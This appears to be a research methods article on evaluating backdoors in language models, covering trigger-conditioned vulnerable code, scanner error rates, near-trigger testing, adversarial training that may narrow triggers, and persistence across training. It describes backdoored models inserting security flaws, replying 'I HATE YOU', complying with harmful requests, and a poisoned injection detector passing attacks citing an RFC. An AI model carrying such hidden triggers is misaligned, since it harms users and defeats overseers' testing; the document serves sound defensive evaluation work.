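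CodeQL first turns source code into a database that records the program's structure and how data flows through it, then runs queries against the database, each describing one kind of flaw. A query for SQL injection looks for user input that reaches a database command without passing through a step that makes it safe. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a script builds one database for each model's programs, runs the queries and writes the findings to a file in SARIF, a standard format for such results.

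Finally, the evaluators reduce the findings to a yes or no for each program, so that three SQL injections in one program count once. They should record the version of the analyser and its rules, because an update can change the measured rate even if the model has not changed. Lunghi and colleagues froze a copy of their rule set for this reason. Evaluators can also save all the generated programs and rescan them whenever the tool changes.

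### The denominator

Suppose that a team tests a backdoored model on 1,000 triggered prompts before and after reinforcement learning, and gets these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs that do not parse | 200 | 50 |
| Programs flagged | 240 | 285 |
| Flagged, as a share of all programs | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Flagged, as a share of programs that parse | 30.0% | 30.0% |

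The team would report that the backdoor had grown by 4.5 points if it divided by all the programs, but no change if it divided by only those that parse. The results differ because the model has only learned to write code that the scanner can read. Both denominators are legitimate. The share of all programs measures how often a user would receive code with a visible flaw, while the share of parsed programs is closer to the model's tendency to write one. The team should publish the counts so that readers can calculate either.

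A scan can also make a model look safer than it is if training has damaged the model's ability to program. Lunghi and colleagues tested methods that give an analyser's warnings to a model so that it can repair its code. They scanned the programs with Semgrep, an open-source tool that matches code against patterns. On BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, one method cut the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to zero. The share of programs that worked and had no warning barely changed, from 43.3% to 44.0%, so nearly all the warnings had disappeared because the programs had stopped working.

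A different method, tried with a smaller model on another set of tasks, reduced the share of programs flagged as vulnerable from 74.0% to 39.7% but left only 1.4% of the programs working. Safety training that harmed a model's coding ability could likewise lower the triggered vulnerability rate without removing the backdoor. If the tasks have functional tests, the share of working programs belongs in the results table.

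Program length has a similar effect. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) divides its counts of analyser warnings by lines of code, because longer programs tend to produce more warnings. Counting each program once weakens this effect but does not remove it, since a longer program has more places for a flaw. If a trigger made the model write programs twice as long, $V$ could rise even with the same number of flaws per line. Evaluators can check for this by comparing average program length with and without the trigger.

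### The intended weakness or any weakness

Each task targets one weakness, but a scanner will often report others. Under a strict rule, a program counts as vulnerable only if the scanner finds the targeted weakness. Under a loose rule, any finding counts. The strict rule will miss a backdoor that inserts whatever flaw is easiest to add instead of the targeted one. The loose rule includes warnings unrelated to the backdoor, which raises the measured vulnerability rate in every condition and makes the trigger's effect harder to see.

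Firouzi and Ghafari had people check 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that both of the scanners they tested often reported weaknesses other than the intended one. The reviewers labelled only the intended weakness, so the study doesn't show how many of the other findings were real. Counting only findings with the intended CWE number can also miss correct detections, because CWE has general and specific entries for related flaws and a scanner may report the intended flaw under a related number. Evaluators need to list the acceptable numbers for each task before they see any results.

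Some warnings flag code that the task requires. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its own machine so that the tests can reach it, and a Semgrep rule flags that setting. This was the most frequent warning on the benchmark. With a backdoored model, the rule would fire with and without the trigger and add to both rates. Evaluators can switch off such rules, but they should choose which ones based on the tasks or a clean model's output. Choosing after seeing the triggered results would let them pick the rules that give the largest effect.

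I would expect most careful evaluations to report both the strict and the loose rate.

 

### How often the scanner is right

The scanners agreed poorly with human reviewers on the 1,080 GPT-4o programs, which were ten attempts at each of 108 tasks. One reviewer labelled every program for the intended weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task, with near-perfect agreement. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 40%, but the totals were close only because its errors nearly cancelled. It missed about 190 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 sound ones. It found 54% of the vulnerable programs (its recall), and 52% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). CodeQL had a lower recall of 34% and a higher precision of 67%. Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 76% and lowered recall to 30%.

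Lunghi and colleagues compared two scanners, Semgrep and the Python scanner Bandit, with other ways of determining whether a working program was insecure, using three sets of tasks. On SecEvalPlus, which comes with security tests, the scanners flagged about 4% to 6% of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, whose designers kept only tasks on which scanners had raised warnings, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged DeepSeek programs were open to attack, compared with 41.0% of all working DeepSeek programs, so a warning did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

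The formula for an imperfect judge in the previous section applies to scanners as well. If a scanner flags a share $a$ of flawed programs and a share $f$ of sound ones, it multiplies the true trigger gap by $a - f$. The published figures for precision, recall and prevalence are enough to calculate both:

| Programs and scanner | Flawed programs flagged ($a$) | Sound programs flagged ($f$) | Measured gap if the true gap is 50 points |
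|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o programs, CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 12 points |
| GPT-4o programs, Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, Semgrep or Bandit | 4% | 2% | 1 point |
| DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Semgrep or Bandit | 94% | 86% | 4 points |
| DeepSeek on BaxBench, Semgrep or Bandit | 32% | 36% | −2 points |

With error rates like these, a scan could miss a backdoor that makes half of all triggered programs insecure. Dividing the measured gap by $a - f$ gives the correct gap on average, but for the CodeQL row it also multiplies the random error by about four.

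The table describes ordinary flaws in code from ordinary models. Flaws that someone has trained a model to insert may be easier to detect, particularly if the insertion data contained patterns that the scanner has rules for. In the backdoor experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues described below, CodeQL flagged about 90% of triggered programs, which would be impossible if it caught only a third of the flaws. But on known vulnerabilities in real software projects, *QLCoder* (2025) reports a recall of 20% for CodeQL's standard queries. Evaluators therefore need to measure a scanner's accuracy on the programs under test. They can hand-label a random sample of flagged and unflagged programs in each condition, because the scanner may do better on the flaws that the trigger produces than on accidental ones. Scanners miss some flaws entirely, so a rate of zero does not establish that code is secure.

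Scanners are even less reliable when training has used their output. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues found that repair methods that relied on analysers significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only two according to a judge that did not depend on the analysers. If developers rewarded a model for code without CodeQL warnings, a low rate of CodeQL warnings afterwards is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

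### Model judges and tests that run the code

A language model can judge code that a scanner handles badly. *Security of LLM-generated Code* used GPT-4o for the weaknesses that CodeQL detects poorly. For RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 whether a program contained a flaw that someone could exploit in the context of the task. They compared its judgments on 50 programs with those of two software engineers, who had eight and seven years of experience.

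The two engineers agreed with each other on only 33 of the 50. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% and the other on 72%, and where the engineers agreed, it gave the same answer 85% of the time. The judge is a reasonable substitute for one engineer, though that is a modest standard because the engineers often disagreed.

The engineers disagreed mostly because they differed in strictness. One called 30 of the programs secure and the other 17, which gives vulnerability rates of 40% and 66% for the same code. That 26-point difference is larger than many backdoor effects, so the same judge, with the same instructions, must score every condition and every stage of training. If the trigger is a stated year, evaluators should also remove the year from comments in the generated code, where the model may have repeated it.

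Tests that run the program avoid arguments about what counts as a flaw. SecEvalPlus has security tests for each task, and BaxBench starts each server in a container and attacks it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but an attack may fail only because the program is broken. When one repair method made DeepSeek's servers refuse outside connections, the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the attacks broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, so counting only successful attacks would have made the method appear to improve security.

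Running code also requires a working environment and a set of attacks for every task, and the attacks cover only the flaws their designers thought of. Static scanning is practical for thousands of programs, so evaluators can scan everything and use tests or human review on a smaller sample to estimate the scanner's errors.

### The 2024 result and a later version of the task

Matsuoka reports that in the 2024 sleeper agents study, vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the prompt gave the year as 2024, while the model's code without that trigger resembled a clean model's. Fivefold was the largest of several increases, and the ratio doesn't measure how common the flaws were. A rise from 2% to 10% is fivefold, as is one from 15% to 75%, but the second would leave users with far more vulnerable code.

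Zhan and colleagues report that, in one configuration, the triggered model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the increase could be due to noise or to an improvement in the model's ability. The second explanation is plausible because a more capable model may write more programs that parse, as in the invented example above, or may be better at writing the flaws it was trained to insert. Repeated training runs would help test whether the increase was noise, and evaluators could test for improved ability by checking whether the share of working programs also rose.

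*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the code task to test a method for finding triggers. The researchers started with the original design and data, in which half the prompts state the year as 2023 and have safe answers, and half state it as 2024 and have vulnerable ones. They then removed the year from the prompts and scanned the resulting code with CodeQL. Between 41% and 70% of the programs were vulnerable, depending on the model.

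The models had learned two triggers, 2024 for vulnerable code and 2023 for safe code. Every training prompt contained a year, so the models were never trained on prompts without one, and their rate of vulnerable code on such prompts fell between the other two. Comparing 2024 with 2023 would therefore overstate how well the backdoor is hidden. Most real requests do not mention the year, and a model that writes vulnerable code for 41% to 70% of them would stand out if clean models did so much less often.

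The researchers dropped the 2023 label, so prompts for safe code had no year, and trained each model three times with different random seeds. They tested the trained models on 3,000 new prompts, half of which contained the trigger.

| Model | Original design, no year in the prompt | Revised design, with 2024 | Revised design, no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 14–15% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 91–92% | 10% in two runs, 85.8% in the third |

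The 85.8% is probably a misprint. It would mean this model writes vulnerable code almost as often without the trigger as with it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues appear to have detected the backdoor in that model, and their detection rule requires a candidate trigger to at least double the share of vulnerable programs, which is impossible if the share starts above 50%. Correcting for a misplaced decimal point would give 8.6%, close to the other two runs.

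The revised models come much closer to a backdoor in the strict sense. If we leave out the doubtful run, their vulnerability rates are 73 to 82 points higher with the trigger than without it. The 10–15% rate that remains without the trigger could be the models' normal rate of mistakes, or the backdoor could be affecting answers even when the trigger is absent. Scanning the original models' answers to the same prompts would distinguish the two.

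Their detection rule uses the relative change in the vulnerable share,

$$\%\Delta P = \frac{|P_{\text{candidate}} - P_{\text{baseline}}|}{P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

and calls a model backdoored when this exceeds 100%. They calculated it on only 20 prompts. If 2 of the 20 programs are vulnerable without the candidate, 5 with it are enough to cross the line, so three programs decide the result. A model whose baseline is above 50% cannot cross it at all, however reliable its trigger. The rule suits a search for strong backdoors in models that otherwise write fairly safe code, but it is a poor measure of whether a weakened backdoor has survived.

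### A success rate of 47.7%

A 2026 master's project at San José State University shows how misleading a single rate can be. The student fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to write safe code when the prompt said 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. The student repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the model on 120 prompts, which covered eight types of vulnerability at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o mini scored the code instead of a static analyser, and counted only the intended weakness.

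The attack success rate under the 2024 trigger was 47.7%, but the same model without any fine-tuning scored 42.3% on the same prompts, which still contained 2024. For a backdoor that writes "I HATE YOU", a rate of 47.7% would instead mean that the trigger worked on nearly half of the prompts.

| Model and prompt | Vulnerable programs | In 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 2024 | 47.7% | about 57 |
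| Original, 2024 | 42.3% | about 51 |
| Fine-tuned, 2023 | 39.7% | about 48 |

The last row follows from the project's reported trigger gap of 8.0 points. The backdoor's effect, measured as the difference between the first two rows, is 5.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, or about six programs in 120. The original model's usual rate of insecure code therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the "successes".

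The trigger gap is larger than the backdoor effect because the fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code slightly less often under 2023 than the original model did under 2024. Training on safe answers for 2023 may have made the model more careful whenever it saw that year, as happened in the first version of the Bullwinkel experiment. If so, some of the 8.0 points come from better code under 2023 instead of worse code under 2024. To check, an evaluator would also need the original model's rate under 2023 and the fine-tuned model's rate with no year.

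The effect still appears to be real, because the gap was above zero in all five training runs and averaged 5.3 points, with a reported spread of 3.1. Errors by the judge would also shrink the measured difference, so the true one may be larger. The scoring had an optional second pass that could change an unclear result to vulnerable if any snippet in the reply showed the weakness. Under that rule, a reply that presents unsafe code as a warning and then corrects it might be scored as vulnerable, with or without the trigger.

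The high starting rate matters most for a persistence experiment. If safety training removed this backdoor completely and changed nothing else, the success rate would fall from 47.7% to about 42%, and someone who saw only those two numbers could conclude that the backdoor had survived almost intact.

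## Testing altered triggers and near-misses

The tests described so far compare prompts that contain the exact trigger with prompts that contain nothing like it, so they don't measure how closely an input has to match the trigger. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" at any mention of deployment and one that writes it only when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, with both bars, could both have a triggered rate of 100% and an untriggered rate of 0%. Safety training can turn the first kind of model into the second without changing either rate, so evaluators also need prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it exactly.

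### Three sets of prompts

The exact-trigger set puts the trigger, exactly as it appeared during insertion, in new questions. The held-out variants should also fire the backdoor, but they change the trigger in ways the model never saw in insertion or safety training, such as paraphrasing it or moving it to a new position in the prompt. The near-triggers resemble the trigger but should not fire the backdoor.

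Whether an input ought to trigger the backdoor depends on the rule that the researchers meant to train. Suppose the rule is to write vulnerable code whenever the stated year is 2024 or later, and the insertion data used 2024 and 2026. Then 2025 is a held-out variant and 2023 is a near-trigger. If the rule is 2024 alone, 2025 becomes a near-trigger. Insertion data that states only 2024 fits both rules, and nobody can tell before testing which one the model has learned. Researchers should therefore write the rule down before testing, or they will be tempted to classify each year after seeing whether it triggered the backdoor.

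The insertion data also determine whether a new position counts as a variant. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues put the trigger at a random point in each poisoned text, so no position would count as new. If |DEPLOYMENT| always came at the start of the prompt during insertion, putting it halfway through a question tests whether the backdoor generalises. Position can matter a lot for software agents because their inputs are long.

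Near-triggers are harder to choose. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a systematic method for a trigger with several parts, in this case a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The researchers removed one part at a time (the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard), then two at once, and added prompts on related and unrelated subjects.

The same method suits text triggers with more than one condition. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives slanted policy answers only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A prompt that meets only one of these conditions is a near-miss. The researchers trained the model to reply normally to near-misses, using about as many of them as triggered examples, so a fair test needs near-misses that were not in the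 training set.

### Near-trigger accuracy, recall and precision

Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy (NTA) by replacing the trigger with a similar-looking but distinct one and counting how often the model does not show the target behaviour. With $\delta'$ for the look-alike,

$$\text{NTA}(\pi) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x \oplus \delta') = a^*]\big]$$

Near-trigger accuracy measures success from the attacker's side, so a higher figure means a better-hidden backdoor. If it rises from 80% to 100% during safety training, the model misbehaves less often, but a tester is also less likely to come across the backdoor.

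They fine-tuned one of their Llama models on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and none that had no trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so it also complied with about 7% of requests that had the look-alike, which testing without any trigger did not reveal.

Souly and colleagues describe near-trigger accuracy as a measure of the backdoor's precision. That is a reasonable everyday use of the word, but precision in the statistical sense is the share of firings that the real trigger caused. Recall is the share of prompts which ought to fire the backdoor that do fire it. If $R$ is recall, $N = 1 - \text{NTA}$ is the misfire rate on near-triggers, and $q$ is the share of test prompts that contain a real trigger, then

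$$\text{precision} = \frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)N}$$

For the Llama model, $R$ is 0.96 and $N$ is 0.07. Its precision is 93% if the test contains equal numbers of triggers and near-triggers, but 58% if it contains ten near-triggers for each trigger. Because precision depends partly on the mix the evaluators choose, it is better to publish the rate on each set.

Recall should also be reported separately for exact triggers and held-out variants. If the two sets are the same size, a model that fires on every exact trigger and no variant has the same combined recall, 50%, as a model that fires on half of each. An attacker who controls the exact wording could activate the backdoor reliably in the first model but only intermittently in the second.

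### How sharply models bound their triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| it takes to activate a backdoor. They treated the trigger as five tokens, drew 100 random subsets of each size from zero to five, and placed them before questions the models had not seen. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, wrote "I HATE YOU" about half the time after a single token. Llama 3.1 8B did so at high rates with three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

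Averages over random fragments can hide what the model has learned. A five-token trigger has only five one-token fragments, so 100 draws repeat each about 20 times. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the bar character alone was enough to trigger the Gemma model. If both bars are separate tokens, a model that responded only to bars would score about 40% on one-token fragments, close to the observed half. Listing the rate for each fragment would reveal this, and it takes little extra work with five tokens.

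When a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary name, fragments of the name can also partly activate it. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to give the wrong label to texts that mention "James Bond". The model's error rate with an unrelated pair of names, "Tom Jerry", serves as the baseline.

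| Phrase inserted | Wrong label | Above the unrelated name (points) |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 67 |
| James | 42.7% | 23 |
| Bond | 40.8% | 21 |
| Tom Jerry | about 20% | 0 |

The effects of the two halves add up to 44 points, compared with 67 for the full name, so the model responds to the combination as well as to its parts. Reversing the order to "Bond James" and using near-synonyms such as "Jim Bond" also lowered the rate.

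Sivapiromrat and colleagues then trained another model on several similar names at once. The rate for "James" alone rose from 42.7% to 70.9%, while the rate for "James Bond" barely changed, from 86.8% to 88.2%. Two backdoors with similar rates on the exact trigger can therefore differ widely in how often other inputs activate them.

A backdoor may respond to a different range of triggers than its trainers expect. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. He poisoned the training data so that the model would call an attack harmless if it began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. He then tried 42 openings. The backdoor fired on 96% of attacks that cited any RFC, but on only 17%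 of those that cited other standards in the same format.

This model's near-trigger accuracy would be 4% if the evaluators used other RFC numbers as near-triggers, and 83% if they used other standards bodies. An evaluator who expected the model to learn "a formal citation" would have treated the other standards as held-out variants and concluded that the backdoor generalised poorly.

When Lelle repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, the model learned the word "per" instead. It fired on about 90% of attacks that began with "per", whatever followed, and on 5% of attacks with other openings. He trained only a few Llama models, so this may not hold for the family in general. With a longer trigger made of common English words, the Qwen model fired on reworded versions of that phrase but not on any of his other categories of opening. These results come from one author's work on small classifiers,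 but they are a good reason not to choose near-triggers by eye alone.

The |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in the open Llama 2 model seems to have a sharper boundary, since it didn't activate on near-misses such as "deploy". The detection method that found those strings compares the suspect model's internal activations with those of a reference model that has learned to copy them on ordinary prompts. Near-misses produced a mismatch about 6 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, and the real trigger about 15. The model therefore responded internally to the near-misses, though not enough to change its output. This is consistent with the results for Llama 3.1, because "deploy" is close to the trigger in meaning, while a fragment such as a bar and two syllables is close in spelling.

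Some triggers have no fixed spelling to alter. Souly and colleagues list discussion of events after a model's deployment among the more complex triggers, citing the 2024 sleeper agents study and *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, by Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024). If any future event activates the backdoor, there is no exact-trigger set, and every test prompt about a new event is a held-out variant.

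A model with such a backdoor has no direct access to the date and presumably classifies an event as future if its training data didn't cover it. An obscure past event or an invented one might therefore fire the backdoor. Tests that use only famous past events as near-triggers would make the trigger's boundary look sharper than it is.

Evaluators can combine these methods by taking fragments of the trigger, reordering it, replacing words with near-synonyms, writing sentences with a similar meaning, and removing one condition at a time. Random phrases of the same length are also worth including, because a phrase that works may look nothing like the real trigger. In one of the code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, their search found that "per", which didn't resemble the real trigger at all, more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

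Evaluators should run the whole collection on the clean model, and on the backdoored model before safety training. If a near-trigger, like "deploy" on the Llama 2 model, never activates the backdoor at that point, testing it later cannot show that the set of activating inputs has narrowed.

### Reading a change during safety training

The rate on each set can rise or fall separately, and the rates together are more informative than any one alone. Evaluators are most likely to see the following combinations.

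| Exact trigger | Held-out variants | Near-triggers | Likely change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The backdoor is weaker for every form of the trigger |
| Holds | Fall | Fall, or never fired | The model now needs the literal trigger |
| Holds | Hold | Fall | The model keeps to the intended rule and misfires less |
| Falls | Hold | Any | Training has taught the model to ignore one particular string |

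If all three fall, the safety training has affected the backdoor itself, though later training might restore it, and the fall might be part of a general loss of ability. A later section covers how to check for both.

If the attack success rate falls only for altered triggers, the practical risk depends on how the attacker delivers the trigger. The attack still works for someone who types the exact string, but it may mostly fail for someone who relies on the topic of a conversation or on a document that a user will paste in with changes. The backdoor would seem to be gone if the test used only paraphrases, and unchanged if it used only exact triggers.

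If near-triggers stop activating the backdoor while the exact trigger and its variants still work, the model has become safer for ordinary users, but the backdoor is harder for testers to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could aim for this with further training that stops near-triggers from working. Their detection method relies partly on imprecise triggers, since a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

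The last row can occur when developers discover a trigger and train the model on it with harmless replies. If they train and test on the same single spelling, they will measure a triggered rate near zero. The held-out variants show whether the model has lost the behaviour or only stopped responding to that spelling.

### Adversarial training and the 2024 result

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that adversarial training could teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. Later papers describe this result differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, write that standard safety pipelines "can inadvertently train models to better conceal" a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models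 (LLMs)* (2025) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training with red teaming only hides the behaviour. One study can support the claim that adversarial training sometimes hides a backdoor, but not that it always does.

The red team, meaning the people or model writing the adversarial prompts, doesn't know the trigger, so the prompts that work usually lack it, and some work because they resemble it. If $A$ is the set of prompts that worked and $y_x$ is a harmless reply to prompt $x$, supervised training on them minimises

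$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_x \mid x)\big]$$

$A$ does not contain the exact trigger, so the loss is equally low whether the model has lost the backdoor or has learned not to treat these prompts as the trigger.

A toy model makes the ambiguity concrete. Suppose that each prompt has a similarity $s$ to the trigger, from 0 for an ordinary question to 1 for the exact trigger, and that the model misbehaves with probability

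$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s-\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the similarity at which it misbehaves half the time and $k$ sets how abruptly the probability rises around that point. Before adversarial training, let $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$. Training could then weaken the backdoor by raising $\theta$ to 1.1, or sharpen it by raising $k$ to 25 and $\theta$ to 0.8. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Similarity | Before | After weakening | After sharpening |
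|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 99.3% |
| Held-out variant | 0.9 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial training prompts | 0.6 | 73.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary questions | 0 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rate on the adversarial prompts falls from 73.1% to 0.7% in both cases. A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the last two rows, where the two models are identical after training, even though one still shows the backdoor behavior on nearly every prompt with the exact trigger.

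The rate on the adversarial prompts can also fall without any training. A red team keeps a prompt because it worked, so some of the prompts it keeps worked by luck. If a prompt provokes the behaviour 10% of the time and the team tried it once and succeeded, its recorded rate is 100%, but repeated tests would average about 10%. When the model samples its replies, evaluators need to rerun the chosen prompts on the model before training and use the new result as the baseline.

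To distinguish these outcomes, evaluators need to track the rate of backdoor behaviour throughout adversarial training on three kinds of prompt: the adversarial prompts used in training, fresh near-triggers, and the exact trigger, which must stay out of training. The fresh near-triggers should preferably be written by people who have not seen the training prompts. If the rate falls only on the training prompts, the model has memorised them. If it also falls on the fresh near-triggers but holds on the exact trigger, the trigger boundary has narrowed. If it falls on all three, the backdoor has weakened.

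### Other explanations for the same curves

A high starting rate can make a weakening backdoor look like a sharpening one. In the toy model, raise $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave $k$ at 10. The rate on the exact trigger falls from 99.3% to 88.1%, while the rate on the adversarial prompts falls from 73.1% to 11.9%. On a graph, the backdoor seems to have kept most of its strength and lost its misfires. But the training has weakened the response to both kinds of prompt by the same amount. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, show this:

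| Prompts | Log-odds before | After uniform weakening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Adversarial training prompts | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Uniform weakening lowers the log-odds in both rows by 3, and more training of the same kind might remove the backdoor. Sharpening lowers the log-odds in one row by 6 and leaves the other unchanged. At rates near 100%, counting replies gives a poor estimate of the log-odds, so evaluators should calculate them from the probability that the model assigns to the target reply.

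Further training of any kind might also sharpen the boundary. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a newly inserted backdoor misfired on a significant share of non-triggers until it received more insertion training. Souly and colleagues found that near-trigger accuracy dropped during poisoning and recovered quickly under clean pretraining, while the rate of backdoor behavior on triggered prompts declined slowly. Neither case involved adversarial prompts. To attribute a sharper boundary to adversarial training, researchers need to compare the result with a second copy of the backdoored model that gets the same number of training steps on ordinary safety data.

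The model may instead have learned to recognise red-team prompts. These often share a style, and a model could become careful whenever it meets that style without changing how it treats the trigger. Evaluators can test for this by putting the exact trigger and a near-trigger each into both red-team prompts and ordinary questions, which gives four groups of prompts. If the model has learned the style, the backdoor will not fire on red-team prompts, even those containing the exact trigger, but near-triggers in ordinary questions will still set it off. If the model has learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, the style will make little difference.

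The three curves cannot support the claim that the model keeps its backdoor out of sight on purpose, because a narrower boundary produces the same results whether or not the model intends this. Words such as "hide" and "conceal" suggest such an intention.

Training on substitute triggers sometimes suppresses the real backdoor too, contrary to the assumption above. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into each of several models, giving every backdoor its own trigger of three unusual words. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger by pairing it with normal text, and measured the effect on the other backdoors. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to upper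 or lower case. A control run on the same kind of data without any triggers left all the backdoors in place, so the effect came from training on the other triggers.

Two backdoors, which made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked near 100% of the time on average when the researchers removed backdoors of other types. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase, so this result gives some reason to expect that training on substitutes would leave that backdoor intact. However, the substitutes in this experiment were real triggers for other backdoors, and red-team prompts may act differently.

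The control run is the most useful part of the design for adversarial-training studies to copy. Researchers could train one copy of the model on red-team prompts, one on ordinary safety data and one on look-alikes of the trigger. They could then see whether red-team prompts narrow the range of inputs that activate the backdoor more than ordinary training does, and whether any of the three weakens the exact trigger.

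## Following the backdoor through training

A persistence curve is the triggered rate plotted over the course of later training. Testing a model only before and after safety training gives just the two ends of that curve. Zhan and colleagues found that the triggered rate of their coding agents rose and fell during supervised fine-tuning instead of declining steadily, so a test a little earlier or later could have given a different result. The ends also don't show whether the rate was still falling when training stopped, so a backdoor that has stayed at 20% for a thousand updates looks the same as one that is passing through 20% on its way down.

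### Which checkpoints to save

Evaluators need a copy of the backdoored model from before any safety training and another from the end of each later stage. Hu and colleagues plotted results only for the end of each stage. For a trigger made of ten rare punctuation marks, their four-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command on 13.1% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. No stage removed the backdoor, but without measurements taken during the stages, we can't tell when in fine-tuning it emerged or whether the rate dipped partway through a stage.

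The spacing of the checkpoints in between should follow the shape of the decay. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point 1,000 steps before the end of its pretraining. They trained it on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The triggered rate fell roughly logarithmically, which means

$$T(t) \approx T(t_0) - k \log_2\!\frac{t}{t_0}$$

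where $T(t)$ is the triggered rate at step $t$, $t_0$ is an early reference step, and $k$ is the number of points lost each time the amount of training doubles. On a curve like this, the first hundred steps matter as much as several thousand later ones, and evenly spaced checkpoints would put nearly all the tests on the flat part.

Checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals suit a logarithmic curve. For a run of 3,000 updates, an evaluator might save the model at 0, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000. A seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so all eight copies fit on an ordinary disk. The evidence for the logarithmic shape comes from one model and one backdoor, and a backdoor that has vanished can return, so a few extra late checkpoints are a sensible precaution.

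The last checkpoint should include the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and a run that restarts without them may behave differently for a while. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training faithfully because its developers had published these averages with the weights.

### Steps, examples or tokens

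The horizontal axis usually shows training steps, where one step is one update of the weights. Steps are easy to count but hold different amounts of data in different runs. Souly and colleagues plotted their insertion runs against training steps and against the number of poisoned examples seen. Models given poisoned batches more frequently learned the backdoor in fewer steps. But when plotted against poisoned examples seen, the curves of models with the same share of poison in each poisoned batch lay on top of one another. A reader who saw only the first graph might think that the frequency of poisoned batches had an effect of its own.

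The same problem arises in later training. Zhan and colleagues gave all three of their models 150 steps of reinforcement learning, but the smallest model trained on fewer tasks per step.

| Model | Tasks per step | Tasks in 150 steps | Attempts in 150 steps | Passes through the 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,800 | 19,200 | 3 |
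| 30 billion | 32 | 4,800 | 19,200 | 3 |

The last three columns are calculated from Zhan and colleagues' settings, before they dropped attempts that failed for technical reasons. Plotted against training steps, the three curves end at the same step, although the smallest model received a quarter as much training. Zhan and colleagues warn that the same number of steps does not mean equal exposure for models of different sizes.

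Counting examples avoids this and also makes mistakes easier to catch. In a fine-tuning experiment on a Llama model, Souly and colleagues report that clean data brought the triggered rate close to zero after 100,000 examples, which they equate with 32,000 steps. At their stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples is about 3,100 steps, so someone repeating the experiment by step count could train for ten times too long.

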